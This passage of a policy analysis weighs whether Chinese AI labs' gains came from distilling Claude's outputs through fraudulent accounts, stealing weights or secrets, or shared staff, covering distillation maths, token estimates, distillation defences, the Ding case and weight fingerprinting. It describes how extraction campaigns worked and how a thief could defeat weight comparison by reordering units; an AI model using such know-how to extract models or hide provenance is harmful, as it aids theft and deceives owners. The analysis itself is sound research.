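The earlier ratio of 243 to 1 in favour of domestic capacity assumed that each lab depended on a separate theft. That assumption does not fit labs that share a common teacher. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the teacher's outputs reach all five labs and give each a 50% chance of success. The probability that all five succeed is then 0.5⁵, or about 0.031, compared with 0.078 under domestic capacity, so the ratio falls to 2.5 to 1. If the outputs gave each lab a 60% chance, the same as domestic capacity, the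 ratio would be 1 to 1 and the five successes would not favour either explanation.

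## How much training on another model's outputs can add

The worked example assumed that training on the outputs of a shared American model gave each lab a 50% or 60% chance of success. Whether the outputs could help that much depends on what a model learns from another model's text, how much text the labs could collect, and how much work remained after training on it.

### Two meanings of distillation

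Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularised the term in 2015 for a method that needs more than the teacher's text. Before it writes a token, a language model gives every token *v* in its vocabulary a score *z*, and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵥ = e^(zᵥ/T) / Σᵤ e^(zᵤ/T)

The temperature *T* is normally 1. Raising it flattens the probabilities, so that the teacher's less likely choices count for more. If one token's score is 3 higher than another's, it is 20 times as probable at a temperature of 1 but only 2.7 times as probable at 3. Training then brings the student's probabilities *q* closer to the teacher's:

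loss = −Σᵥ pᵥ log qᵥ

After the words "the capital of Australia is", a teacher model might assign probabilities of 90% to Canberra, 6% to Sydney and 1% to Melbourne. A student model trained on these probabilities learns the right answer and also which wrong answers are plausible.

A customer who pays for access to Claude gets the text without these probabilities. The student can only train on the token that the teacher happened to write:

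loss = −log q(written token)

In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert points out that a lab with access only to a model's text can't do distillation in the technical sense, which means training on the model's probabilities for every possible next token. He says "synthetic data" is a better name for the current practice. The two methods are closely related, though. If the text is sampled at a temperature of 1, the loss from training on it equals, on average, the loss from training on the full probabilities. A lab with only the text therefore gets the same training signal with more noise, and needs more examples.

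### Where the borrowed text enters

Lambert says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that outside text matters most in supervised fine-tuning and mid-training. Mid-training continues pretraining's next-token prediction on a smaller, carefully chosen set of texts, such as worked solutions. Fine-tuning sets have typically contained about a million prompts with good answers. The prompts are often harder to get than the answers, especially when they come with a working environment in which the model can practise later.

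Labs also use strong models to clean and rewrite documents they already have. Lambert thinks most distillation is of this fairly benign kind, which uses many tokens to produce a few good ones.

A stronger model can also grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, and Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude this way. Lambert doubts this helped much. Such grades are unreliable, a model like Claude Fable 5 costs too much to judge every attempt in a large run, and DeepSeek's requests were few and spread over many accounts. DeepSeek may have been running a small experiment or collecting examples to train its own grader.

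### Why the student still has to practise

In reinforcement learning, Claude's answers can't replace the student model's own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing at this stage, so the lab still has to pay for most of it.

Borrowed examples can make the attempts more productive. Suppose a lab uses GRPO and the model makes 16 attempts at each problem. If all 16 fail, every score equals the group's average and the model learns nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

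1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model succeeds on 0.1% of its attempts, only 1.6% of the groups contain a success. If fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions raises the success rate to 5%, 56% of the groups contain one, so the same amount of computing produces 35 times as many useful groups. But if the model already succeeds 30% of the time, 99.7% of its groups contain a success, and better starting examples can add almost no more useful groups. These rates are illustrative, but they show why training on another model's outputs should help most when a lab enters a new kind of task.

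In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), distillation followed by reinforcement learning on the same questions worked better than either method alone, which fits this account. So a lab that is good at reinforcement learning gets more out of a teacher. Without a teacher, a lab could start with easier problems or fine-tune its model on the model's own rare successes, but it would need more compute.

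### How much text the labs could have collected

Anthropic counted exchanges, each of them a request and a response. Lambert guesses that an exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which gives these totals:

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | At 10,000 tokens each | At 25,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 3.75 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion | 85 billion |
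| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | 325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288 billion | 720 billion |

The model outputs at issue in Anthropic's February complaint about three labs come to roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens, nearly all of them attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open American model that Lambert helped build, contained about 20 billion tokens. Lambert thinks a set ten times that size would be quite reasonable, and that the data Moonshot and MiniMax collected could meaningfully improve their post-training.

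The guess about exchange length may be too high. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained about 100 billion tokens, or under 8,000 per exchange. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which, taken literally, suggests closer to 1,000 per exchange. At that length, Moonshot and MiniMax together would have obtained only about 16 billion tokens. In a long coding session, much of each exchange may also consist of files and earlier messages that the user's software resends, from which the student model learns little about Claude.

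Even the higher figures are small compared with the amount of pretraining data. Moonshot's 34 to 85 billion tokens equal 0.2% to 0.5% of the text it used to pretrain Kimi K2. This limits how much Claude could have contributed to the model's general knowledge, but not to its skills, because fine-tuning can improve skills with far less data.

The outputs probably cost little too. At the $15 per million tokens that Moonshot charges for Kimi K3's output, MiniMax's 130 to 325 billion tokens would cost $2 million to $5 million, compared with the $141 million MiniMax spent on computing for research and development in a year. The agencies say the labs also saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. Lambert sees outputs as a way for companies that have money but can't get enough chips to buy computing, and getting around a ban on accounts is much easier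 than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

### What DeepSeek's own models show

The best public evidence on how much one model can learn from another's outputs comes from R1, because DeepSeek let others see and use the model's reasoning. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers, with no further reinforcement learning. Epoch AI compares these models' scores on AIME and MATH, which test competition mathematics, and GPQA, which tests graduate-level science.

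| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student did well on MATH but badly on the other two tests. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. The largest student kept 80% of R1's advantage over guessing, and the smallest kept 19%. Distillation therefore depends on the student having enough capacity of its own, and a single test can greatly overstate how much of R1's ability the student has gained.

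Epoch says about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude might have approached that total if they were as long as Lambert's upper guess. Lambert calls their effect on DeepSeek's next large model negligible. That seems right for a general model, but that many exchanges could still be useful for one narrow skill.

DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 also compares two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The version trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 47% on AIME and 55% on GPQA, while the version fine-tuned on R1's answers scored 72.6% and 62.1%. For a model of this size, learning from a stronger model worked better and cost less.

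The result was different for a large model. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained DeepSeek-V3, without any examples of reasoning first. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71%, within nine points of the finished R1. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. DeepSeek fixed these problems in R1, partly by starting with a few thousand examples of reasoning.

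R1-Zero may have had some exposure to American models' outputs, because some web pages in the pretraining data of its base model, V3, contained answers from OpenAI models. But those answers didn't include o1's hidden reasoning, so they are very unlikely to have taught V3 to reason at length. The Chinese labs' leading models are much more like V3 than like a 32-billion-parameter model. Experiments on small student models therefore probably overstate how much these labs gain from training on another model's outputs.

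### Learning from a teacher that hides its reasoning

The models distilled from R1 were trained on its full reasoning. American companies now mostly hide their models' reasoning or show a summary, and Lambert thinks text without the full reasoning is very hard to train on. Kevin Xu, in Interconnected, says the reasoning is exactly what the labs want. Anthropic reports that Moonshot, in a later phase of its campaign, tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

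Small experiments suggest that hiding a model's written reasoning partly protects it against distillation. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine defences on three benchmarks, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher and a 7-billion-parameter model as the student. Removing the written reasoning cut the effect of distillation on mathematics to 46% of its unprotected level. The other 26 combinations of defence and benchmark left the effect at 93% or more. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), student models gained some ability from the reasoning summaries of commercial models.

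The agencies advise American companies to alter their responses subtly when they suspect distillation. *DistillGuard* gives little support for this, since altering the teacher's answers did not consistently harm the student, however strong the alteration. But the teacher and student came from the same model family, and frontier labs may have better defences.

### The estimates side by side

Everyone who has estimated the effect of distillation has some stake in the answer, so the table gives each view with the position of the person or organization that holds it.

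| Source | Position and interests | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, CISA and FBI | Security agencies of China's main rival in AI; OpenAI and Anthropic supported their investigation | The core of the labs' strategy, with much shorter development times |
| Epoch AI | A research organisation; OpenAI funded its FrontierMath benchmark | A several-fold saving in computing, probably short of tenfold |
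| Lambert | Builds open models and trains them on other models' outputs | Useful for entering new domains, but declining in importance |
| A researcher at Zyphra | Works for an AI company that also distils | Helpful for a quick start, but oversold |
| Xu, in Interconnected | A technology investor who has visited the labs | A shortcut that independent labs need more than large firms do |

The agencies give no figure, so only Epoch's estimate can be checked against numbers. It relies on three comparisons. Without distillation, a developer would need several times as much pretraining computation to match the GPQA scores of models distilled from R1, and hundreds of times as much or more to match their MATH scores. These two figures are so far apart that Epoch distrusts both. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one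 part of its training recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, but come close to them in some comparisons. For example, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

These comparisons measure different things (computation, data and size), and Epoch describes its conclusion as a weak guess. It also warns that distilled models can do well on the tests their developers had in mind but worse on others. For instance, OpenAI's mini models often do badly on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge.

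If distillation cut the necessary computing to a third across all skills, it would save a lab six to ten months by the earlier conversion, as much as most estimates of the entire Chinese lag. Lambert's account implies a smaller saving. Fine-tuning contributed a larger share of a model's performance before labs scaled up reinforcement learning, so training on another model's answers now contributes less. The strongest model is also often not the best teacher. OpenThoughts and Olmo, two open projects that publish their fine-tuning data, have struggled to improve their recipes by switching to stronger teachers, and a smaller model often works better.

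Labs can also train on the outputs of open-weight models instead of Claude's. If a lab can learn nearly as much from GLM or DeepSeek, losing access to Claude does it little harm, however heavily it used Claude before. Agentic skill was an exception in February 2026, when Lambert thought no other model quite matched Claude, but he expected Claude's advantage to shrink within months.

Xu's distinction between independent labs and large firms doesn't predict which companies distil most. Anthropic attributed more exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba than to the three start-ups combined. A large firm may need outside data less but still take it because it is cheap.

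The counts also allow a rough test of the agencies' view that distillation is the core of the labs' progress. If it were, the labs that did the most distillation should tend to do best. In Anthropic's February figures, MiniMax had nearly 90 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek, yet DeepSeek had the stronger record. The figures cover only three labs, and DeepSeek may have used OpenAI's models or undetected accounts instead. Still, the pattern does not fit the theory that the teacher's outputs matter more than what a lab does with them.

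### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

The agencies' one claim specific enough to check is that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The suspicion is understandable because Moonshot said at K3's launch that the model performed "competitively" with Fable 5. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) called Fable 5 the most advanced model widely available.

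Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, 37 days later. Fable 5 was unavailable for about half of that time. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals with immediate effect (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026). Access resumed worldwide on 1 July. Moonshot could therefore have used the model for about three days in June and 15 in July, and the Moonshot employee who joked about training K3 in 15 days counted only the July days.

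Moonshot could have collected a useful amount of data in those three days. The campaign that Anthropic linked to Alibaba averaged 640,000 exchanges a day. At that rate, Moonshot could have gathered 1.9 million exchanges before the order, more than a typical fine-tuning set contains.

After fine-tuning K3, Moonshot AI still had the harder task of training its nine specialists (one for each of three kinds of task at each of three levels of effort) and merging them. During merging, a student model writes its own answers, and training rewards it for tokens to which the relevant specialist assigns a higher probability than the student does. This is close to distillation in Hinton's sense and requires the teacher's probabilities, so Moonshot could do it with its own specialists but not with Claude.

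Data from Fable 5 would have been most useful in the fine-tuning at the start of this sequence. If Moonshot had finished collecting it on 12 June, it would have had 34 days to fine-tune a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, train the specialists, merge them and test the result. MiniMax needed three weeks for the reinforcement learning of its much smaller M1. Moonshot could have trained its specialists in parallel, so the schedule isn't impossible, but it would have had to base all its post-training on data only a few days old. Data collected in July could have affected only some late adjustments.

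Lambert concludes that Fable 5 probably had no impact on K3 as a teacher, though it could help later models. The dates support this, but they don't rule out that Moonshot extracted the data, because it could have used the data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in October. The agencies matched teachers to the wrong versions of several other models.

Older American models are more plausible teachers for K3. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes several Claude and GPT models from 2025. If Moonshot did use them, K3 has overtaken them. codepointer reports that K3 scores 57.1 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 59.9 for Fable 5 and 55.7 for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is newer than every Claude model on the list except Fable 5. Copying alone is unlikely to produce that result, but a student model can surpass its teacher when it learns from several models and then trains on its own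 attempts. Lambert recalls a time when Anthropic's best model was the mid-sized Sonnet, which he believes learned from the larger Opus.

The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), by contrast, suggests that K3's gaps in hacking and mathematics could be signs of distillation. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many fields, K3 scored 56% with tools and Fable 5 scored 63%. On CritPt, a set of research problems in physics, K3 scored 23.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3%.

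The suggestion is somewhat plausible for hacking, because American companies restrict what their models will do there and a student model can't copy answers it never sees. Fable 5 passes some requests to a weaker model, and did so on 35% of the tasks in one of Moonshot AI's own coding tests, so anyone distilling Fable 5 would sometimes have been learning from the weaker model. The gap in science and mathematics is harder to explain this way. Lambert names CritPt as the kind of domain in which a lab could use an American model's answers to get started, so a low score there might equally mean that Moonshot had done little distillation in physics, or reflect its emphasis on coding and office work.

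Chinese state media have gone further and denied that distillation could explain K3 at all. *正听丨美政客炒作Kimi K3蒸馏Fable很外行* (Hu 胡, 2026), a column in the official Science and Technology Daily, cites K3's published innovations and high rankings. It also quotes the American physicist Stephen Hsu, who said that Moonshot had built a large original design from scratch rather than compressing another model. This is a good answer to a claim that K3 is a compressed copy of a larger model, but the agencies' claim is about K3's training data.

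### What a shared teacher can and can't explain

Access to the same American models may well explain some of the clustering in the Chinese labs' release dates and skills. When a model with a new skill goes on sale, every lab with accounts can start collecting examples in the same week, and each then needs some months to turn them into a product. Anthropic says Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba all targeted coding and tool use, which are among the Chinese models' common strengths.

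However, the worked example's 50% chance of success from outputs alone is much too high for a lab that can't do the rest of the work itself. The more realistic alternative explanation to unaided domestic capacity is the mixture of capacity and distillation considered earlier. The labs' parallel success can't rule out that mixture, but it counts against the idea that the outputs substituted for ability.

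### How to measure the contribution

CNAS proposed training a Chinese lab's base model with and without the distilled data. Anthropic could run a cheaper version of this experiment. Moonshot has published the weights of Kimi K2 from before post-training, and Anthropic presumably has records of the 3.4 million exchanges it attributed to Moonshot. Anthropic could fine-tune one copy of K2 on those exchanges, a second on answers from open-weight models to the same prompts, and a third on the best of K2's own answers. It would then give all three the same reinforcement learning and compare how much computing each needed to reach a given score.

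By the six-operations rule, fine-tuning on 85 billion tokens would take 6 × 32 billion × 85 billion, or about 1.6 × 10²² operations, roughly half a percent of what K2's pretraining took. The reinforcement learning would probably cost more, but MiniMax spent only about $535,000 on it for M1, so the whole experiment should cost far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars CNAS had in mind for frontier-scale runs.

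The second copy matters most for policy, because the labs would turn to open-weight models if they lost access to Claude. The experiment would miss any exchanges that Anthropic failed to detect and any special skill Moonshot has in using such data. Moonshot could fill those gaps by publishing a dated list of its fine-tuning data and the results of its internal tests on each part of that data. Lambert's view would gain support if the first copy's lead disappeared after reinforcement learning. A lasting lead across many skills would support an estimate closer to Epoch's.

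## Stolen weights and trade secrets

A lab that trains on an American model's outputs still has to build and train a model of its own. A stolen copy of the weights would save it that work, and stolen trade secrets could save it many experiments. As of early December 2026, no public evidence shows that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai or MiniMax had either. How much this lack of evidence matters depends on how many firms could benefit from one theft and what traces it would leave.

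### The Ding case

The best-documented theft of AI secrets for use in China took place at Google. Linwei Ding joined the company in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. He copied their contents into the notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

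The files covered the design of Google's own AI chips, the machines built around them, the network cards that connect those machines, and the software that divides work among thousands of chips. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes these as secrets about the infrastructure for training and running large models, and doesn't mention model weights.

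Two Chinese start-ups, Rongshu and Zhisuan, stood to gain. Rongshu had offered Ding the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. Ding founded Zhisuan to build software for managing clusters of AI chips, and a company document circulated to its chat group said of Google's platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Neither start-up is one of the five labs. Ding argued in court that he had never managed to disclose the secrets, according to Courthouse News.

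Even if the files had reached the five labs, some would have helped more than others. Specifications for Google's chips are little help to a lab that trains on Nvidia's. Software that keeps thousands of chips busy would be more useful, though DeepSeek has developed and published a lot of its own.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts and upheld the others (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*) and found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).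 The evidence suggested only that Ding had come to want to make money from it.

On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing the conviction.

The ruling undercuts one influential account of the case. Mahmood (2026) told a House committee, in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers had prompted the thefts. The testimony cites the Justice Department's announcement of the verdict, but the announcement does not contain that claim.

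### Other public evidence

In October 2026 the American government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities over the Ding case. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists them as Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a start-up incubator that had acquired 7% of Zhisuan. Nothing in the published case shows that MiraclePlus passed on any secrets, though an incubator with stakes in many young companies could easily spread them.

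Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, makes the much broader claim that insiders believe foreign states regularly steal the weights of frontier models. The claim, which comes from a 2025 report by Gladstone AI, an American company that studies AI risks, doesn't name any lab that received stolen weights. Mahmood's testimony also mentions a Chinese espionage group that sent deceptive emails to OpenAI staff. This shows that hackers have tried to get into American labs, but not that they obtained a model.

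Another recent case has no apparent link to China. A former OpenAI engineer is accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, and prosecutors pointed to the engineer's ties to Saudi Arabia, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. In September, American agencies accused all five Chinese labs of distillation, CyberScoop reported.

### How far stolen technology spreads

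Cases from other industries give some support to the premise that theft helps only a few firms. In 2011 the Chinese wind-turbine maker Sinovel obtained control software from an employee of its American supplier, AMSC, and used it in its own turbines. An American jury convicted Sinovel in 2018. Companies in one state-owned group, Pangang, paid an American consultant more than $20 million for DuPont's secret process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. Both buyers had good reason not to share what they had obtained with their competitors.

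A state intelligence service might be more willing to share stolen files with many labs, since files are easy to copy. The Soviet Union had a commission that collected requests from its industrial ministries and distributed stolen Western documents to their institutes. East Germany did much the same. The economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson matched East German informants' reports to the industries they concerned, and estimated that without the spying, the productivity gap with West Germany would have been 6.3 percentage points larger by the end of the Cold War. The gains were greatest in industries already close to the West German level, which is a reason to take seriously the possibility that theft helps near-frontier labs.

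But Soviet and East German factories belonged to the state and, unlike the Chinese labs, didn't compete for customers. The clearest Chinese cases also involve state industry. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, tried to obtain GE Aviation's designs for engine fan blades while state-owned companies were developing a Chinese airliner and an engine for it. An American jury convicted Xu in 2021.

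Sharing a stolen model also increases the risk of exposure. Suppose, for illustration, that each firm holding the model has a 10% chance per year of giving the secret away, through a careless employee or a defector. The chance of exposure within two years would be 19% with one firm and 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) with five. An intelligence service that wanted to keep its access to an American lab would therefore have a strong reason to supply one trusted recipient, or to keep the material for its own use.

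Several firms can still benefit if each arranges its own theft. Between 2018 and 2023, American prosecutors charged three former Apple engineers with taking secrets about self-driving cars. Each engineer was seeking or starting work with a Chinese company around the time of the alleged theft. South Korean prosecutors have brought separate cases over Samsung's memory-chip technology reaching two Chinese manufacturers, ChangXin Memory and Chengdu Gaozhen. Each group of cases had a single victim, but the thefts were separate, so each new recipient depended on a different recruit.

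Stolen technology spreads furthest when the thief sells or publishes it. In October 2022 someone broke into NovelAI, a small American company, and its image-generating model soon appeared online. Hobbyists used it in many of their own models. Brokers can also spread stolen technology, on a smaller scale. According to the Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026), an Australian stole eight secret hacking tools from an American defence contractor between 2022 and 2025. The broker involved advertises that it resells such tools to various customers.

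In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online, when Meta was giving them only to approved researchers. Hobbyists and academics soon built on them. No such leak is publicly known for the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A public leak would have helped labs everywhere, and the owner would have noticed it. A private sale to several Chinese labs would be harder to detect.

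Employees can also later carry a stolen secret to another lab in their memories, which they can't do with weights. Once a lab has adopted a stolen training method, the method becomes part of ordinary work there, and an engineer who leaves may take it to a competitor without knowing where it came from. This kind of transfer is difficult to prove. Engineers hired by the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC from the American company Micron brought confidential files with them, and UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020. UMC had been developing memory chips for a Chinese company, Fujian Jinhua, but an American judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024 because prosecutors hadn't proved its part in the theft.

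The premise therefore holds up much better for theft in the strict sense than for distillation. In the earlier example, a 10% chance that a single leak had supplied all five labs reduced the ratio in favour of domestic capacity from 243 to 3.8. If these cases make 1% seem more reasonable, the ratio is about 34, before accounting for the designs that the labs took from DeepSeek.

### How to recognise copied weights

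A large model's size makes it harder to steal, but not impossible. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes. A thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy it in a little over six hours. Copying it at a hundredth of that speed to avoid attention would take 26 days.

If the thief then published the model, its owner could recognise it by comparing parameters. Take the same matrix from both models, write out its numbers as two long lists *a* and *b*, and calculate their cosine similarity:

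similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

Identical lists score 1. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately should score close to zero, even if they have the same design and learned from the same text. For unrelated random lists of *n* numbers, the typical size of the score is 1/√n, or 0.0002 for a matrix of 25 million numbers. Fine-tuning a stolen model changes its weights only slightly, so the copy should still score close to 1. A score of 0.9 would therefore be practically conclusive evidence that one model was derived from the other.

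Such comparisons have exposed copying before. In 2024 a team of Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that could read images. Developers noticed that its weights looked like those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from the Chinese company ModelBest, with a little random noise added. Llama3-V could also read ancient characters on bamboo strips that ModelBest's partners at Tsinghua University had photographed and labelled themselves, and it made the same mistakes as ModelBest's model. The students apologised and withdrew Llama3-V.

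A more careful thief could reorder the units inside each layer. The model would still give the same answers, but a weight-by-weight comparison with the original would fail. Investigators would then have to compare properties that reordering doesn't change, such as how widely the weights in each matrix vary. Long further training makes the task even harder, because it moves the weights away from their original values.

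### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

A comparison of this second kind led to a public dispute in July 2025, days after Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. An anonymous group called HonestAGI said Huawei had built the model from Qwen2.5-14B, one of Alibaba's open models, instead of training it from scratch. A developer can convert a model this way by copying each feed-forward layer several times to make the experts, then training the enlarged model further.

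HonestAGI focused on the attention layers, which such an enlargement would leave intact. For each layer, it calculated the standard deviation of the numbers in each attention matrix. This gave a curve for each model, showing how the spread changed from the first layer to the last. The group measured a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' curves, where 1 is a perfect match, and said that other pairs of models usually scored below 0.7.

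Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the charge, saying it had developed and trained the model on Huawei's Ascend chips and had not continued training another company's model. It acknowledged using some open-source code, which it said carried the required licence notices. A reply on HonestAGI's own project page criticized the method, reporting scores of 0.84 to 0.87 for three other pairs of models, each including one from Baichuan, another Chinese lab.

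If those figures are right, a correlation of 0.927 is much less remarkable than it sounded. Any two curves that rise steadily will correlate strongly, whatever the reason, as sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain do. Each curve also reduces the millions of numbers in each layer to a single number. The test would be convincing only if someone had first tried it on many models of known origin and measured how often it gave false alarms.

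An anonymous writer who claimed to have worked on Pangu then accused the team of copying more than one outside model, but gave no data that outsiders could check. Huawei's best response would have been to publish dated copies of the weights from early in training. Without them, the comparison doesn't settle whether the team copied.

Alibaba had published Qwen2.5-14B under a licence that allows others to modify it, so even if HonestAGI was right, this would not have been theft of secret weights. The complaint was about missing credit and a false claim of originality. The comparison was possible only because both sets of weights were public.

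### Traces that only the owner could find

Outsiders can't compare the weights of Kimi K3 and Claude, because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's. But Anthropic can download the published models of all five labs and check them against every version of Claude, and OpenAI and Google can do the same with their own models. All three companies have complained publicly about distillation, using evidence that is much weaker and harder to interpret than a match between weights would be. None of them has announced such a match.

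This check misses models that the labs keep private, such as Qwen4-Max. It also misses cases where a lab runs a stolen model on its own chips and trains a new model on the outputs. The lab would see the full probabilities and hidden reasoning that paying customers never see, and nobody could cut off its access. Because the new model would have its own weights, the theft would leave at most a resemblance in style, as ordinary distillation does.

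The distillation campaigns are some evidence against weight theft. If MiniMax had already had a recent Claude model, it would have had little reason to hold 13 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. This isn't conclusive, because a lab might have stolen an old model and want a newer one, or might lack the chips to run the model it stole.

| What the lab stole | What it would leave in a published model | Who could find it |
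|---|---|---|
| Weights, released after more training | Closely related parameters | The owner, or anyone if the original is public |
| Weights, used privately as a teacher | Similar style and answers | Nobody could tell it from distillation |
| Source code | Nothing in the weights, but the lab's own published code might repeat names, comments or errors | The owner |
| Training methods | Usually nothing, apart from odd settings that match | The owner, with difficulty |
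| Data-centre designs | Nothing | Investigators or former staff |

A matching token vocabulary is some evidence that a model was stolen, because a stolen model would come with its owner's vocabulary and replacing it would take extra training. But some overlap is innocent. Alibaba, for example, openly based Qwen's vocabulary on one that OpenAI had published.

Stolen methods are the hardest to detect. A learning-rate schedule or a recipe for mixing training data affects how good the finished model is, but many different recipes could produce equally good models, so a model's quality doesn't show which one was used. The best evidence would come from the labs' own dated files and messages and from the testimony of former staff, as it did with Ding.

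### How much the silence counts

Finding nothing lowers the probability of theft only so far as a theft would probably have come to light. If *d* is the chance that it would have done so by now, then

new odds of theft = old odds × (1 − d)

Suppose someone starts with a 20% suspicion that a lab released a modified copy of an American model. If there was a 90% chance that the owner would have detected and announced the copying, the lack of an announcement lowers the suspicion to about 2.4%. For stolen training methods, that chance might be only 20%, and the same suspicion would fall only to 17%. These figures are illustrative, but the lack of an announcement is clearly strong evidence against copied weights and only weak evidence against stolen methods.

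Both the thief and the victim have reasons to keep a theft quiet. A lab that had stolen something would hide it, and an American company might not want customers and investors to know that its model weights had been stolen. Officials may also keep a discovery secret to protect their sources. A hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, from the *New York Times*. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government.

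The American government has a reason to publicly accuse any Chinese lab that it believes stole trade secrets. The law behind the October sanctions requires it to penalise foreigners who took part in or benefited from significant thefts of American trade secrets, and it used that law against a little-known start-up. It would surely have liked to use it against a famous lab, but the evidence may be classified, or a trade negotiation may have made the timing awkward.

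Thefts also take time to discover. Google learned of Ding's main uploads in late December 2023, 19 months after they began, and only after finding out that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. The public first heard of them in March 2024. A theft that helped DeepSeek build R1 in late 2024 has had about that long to surface, but one that helped Moonshot build Kimi K3 in 2026 could easily still be undetected.

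## Shared universities, employers and staff

The five labs hire from the same universities and mostly in the same three cities, and leading figures at two of them once wrote a paper together. An engineer who moves between labs can bring a stolen training method, but will also bring everything they learned honestly at the old job. These ties link the labs' successes, as DeepSeek's designs do. But the people are part of China's domestic capacity, so sharing staff is quite different from sharing the outputs of American models.

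### Where the founders came from

Tsinghua University in Beijing is the main academic link. White, a PyTorch Foundation executive who visited the labs in April 2026, writes in *Eight Days in China* that Z.ai began at Tsinghua and developed the architecture behind its GLM models with the university's Knowledge Engineering Group. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot with Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin, studied at Tsinghua, joined its faculty and did research at Google and Meta. He and Z.ai's Tang Jie both co-authored the 2021 paper that introduced GLM.

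The other three labs have different origins. MiniMax's founders were computer vision researchers at SenseTime, a Chinese company best known for facial recognition. DeepSeek came out of a hedge fund. Lin Junyang joined Alibaba's research academy in 2019, straight after a master's degree, and took over the Qwen project three years later, according to Caixin Global (2026).

White also lists Alibaba among MiniMax's backers, so Alibaba has stakes in three of the other four labs. Shareholders usually see accounts and business plans rather than training code, so a shared investor is probably a weaker link than shared staff.

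### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

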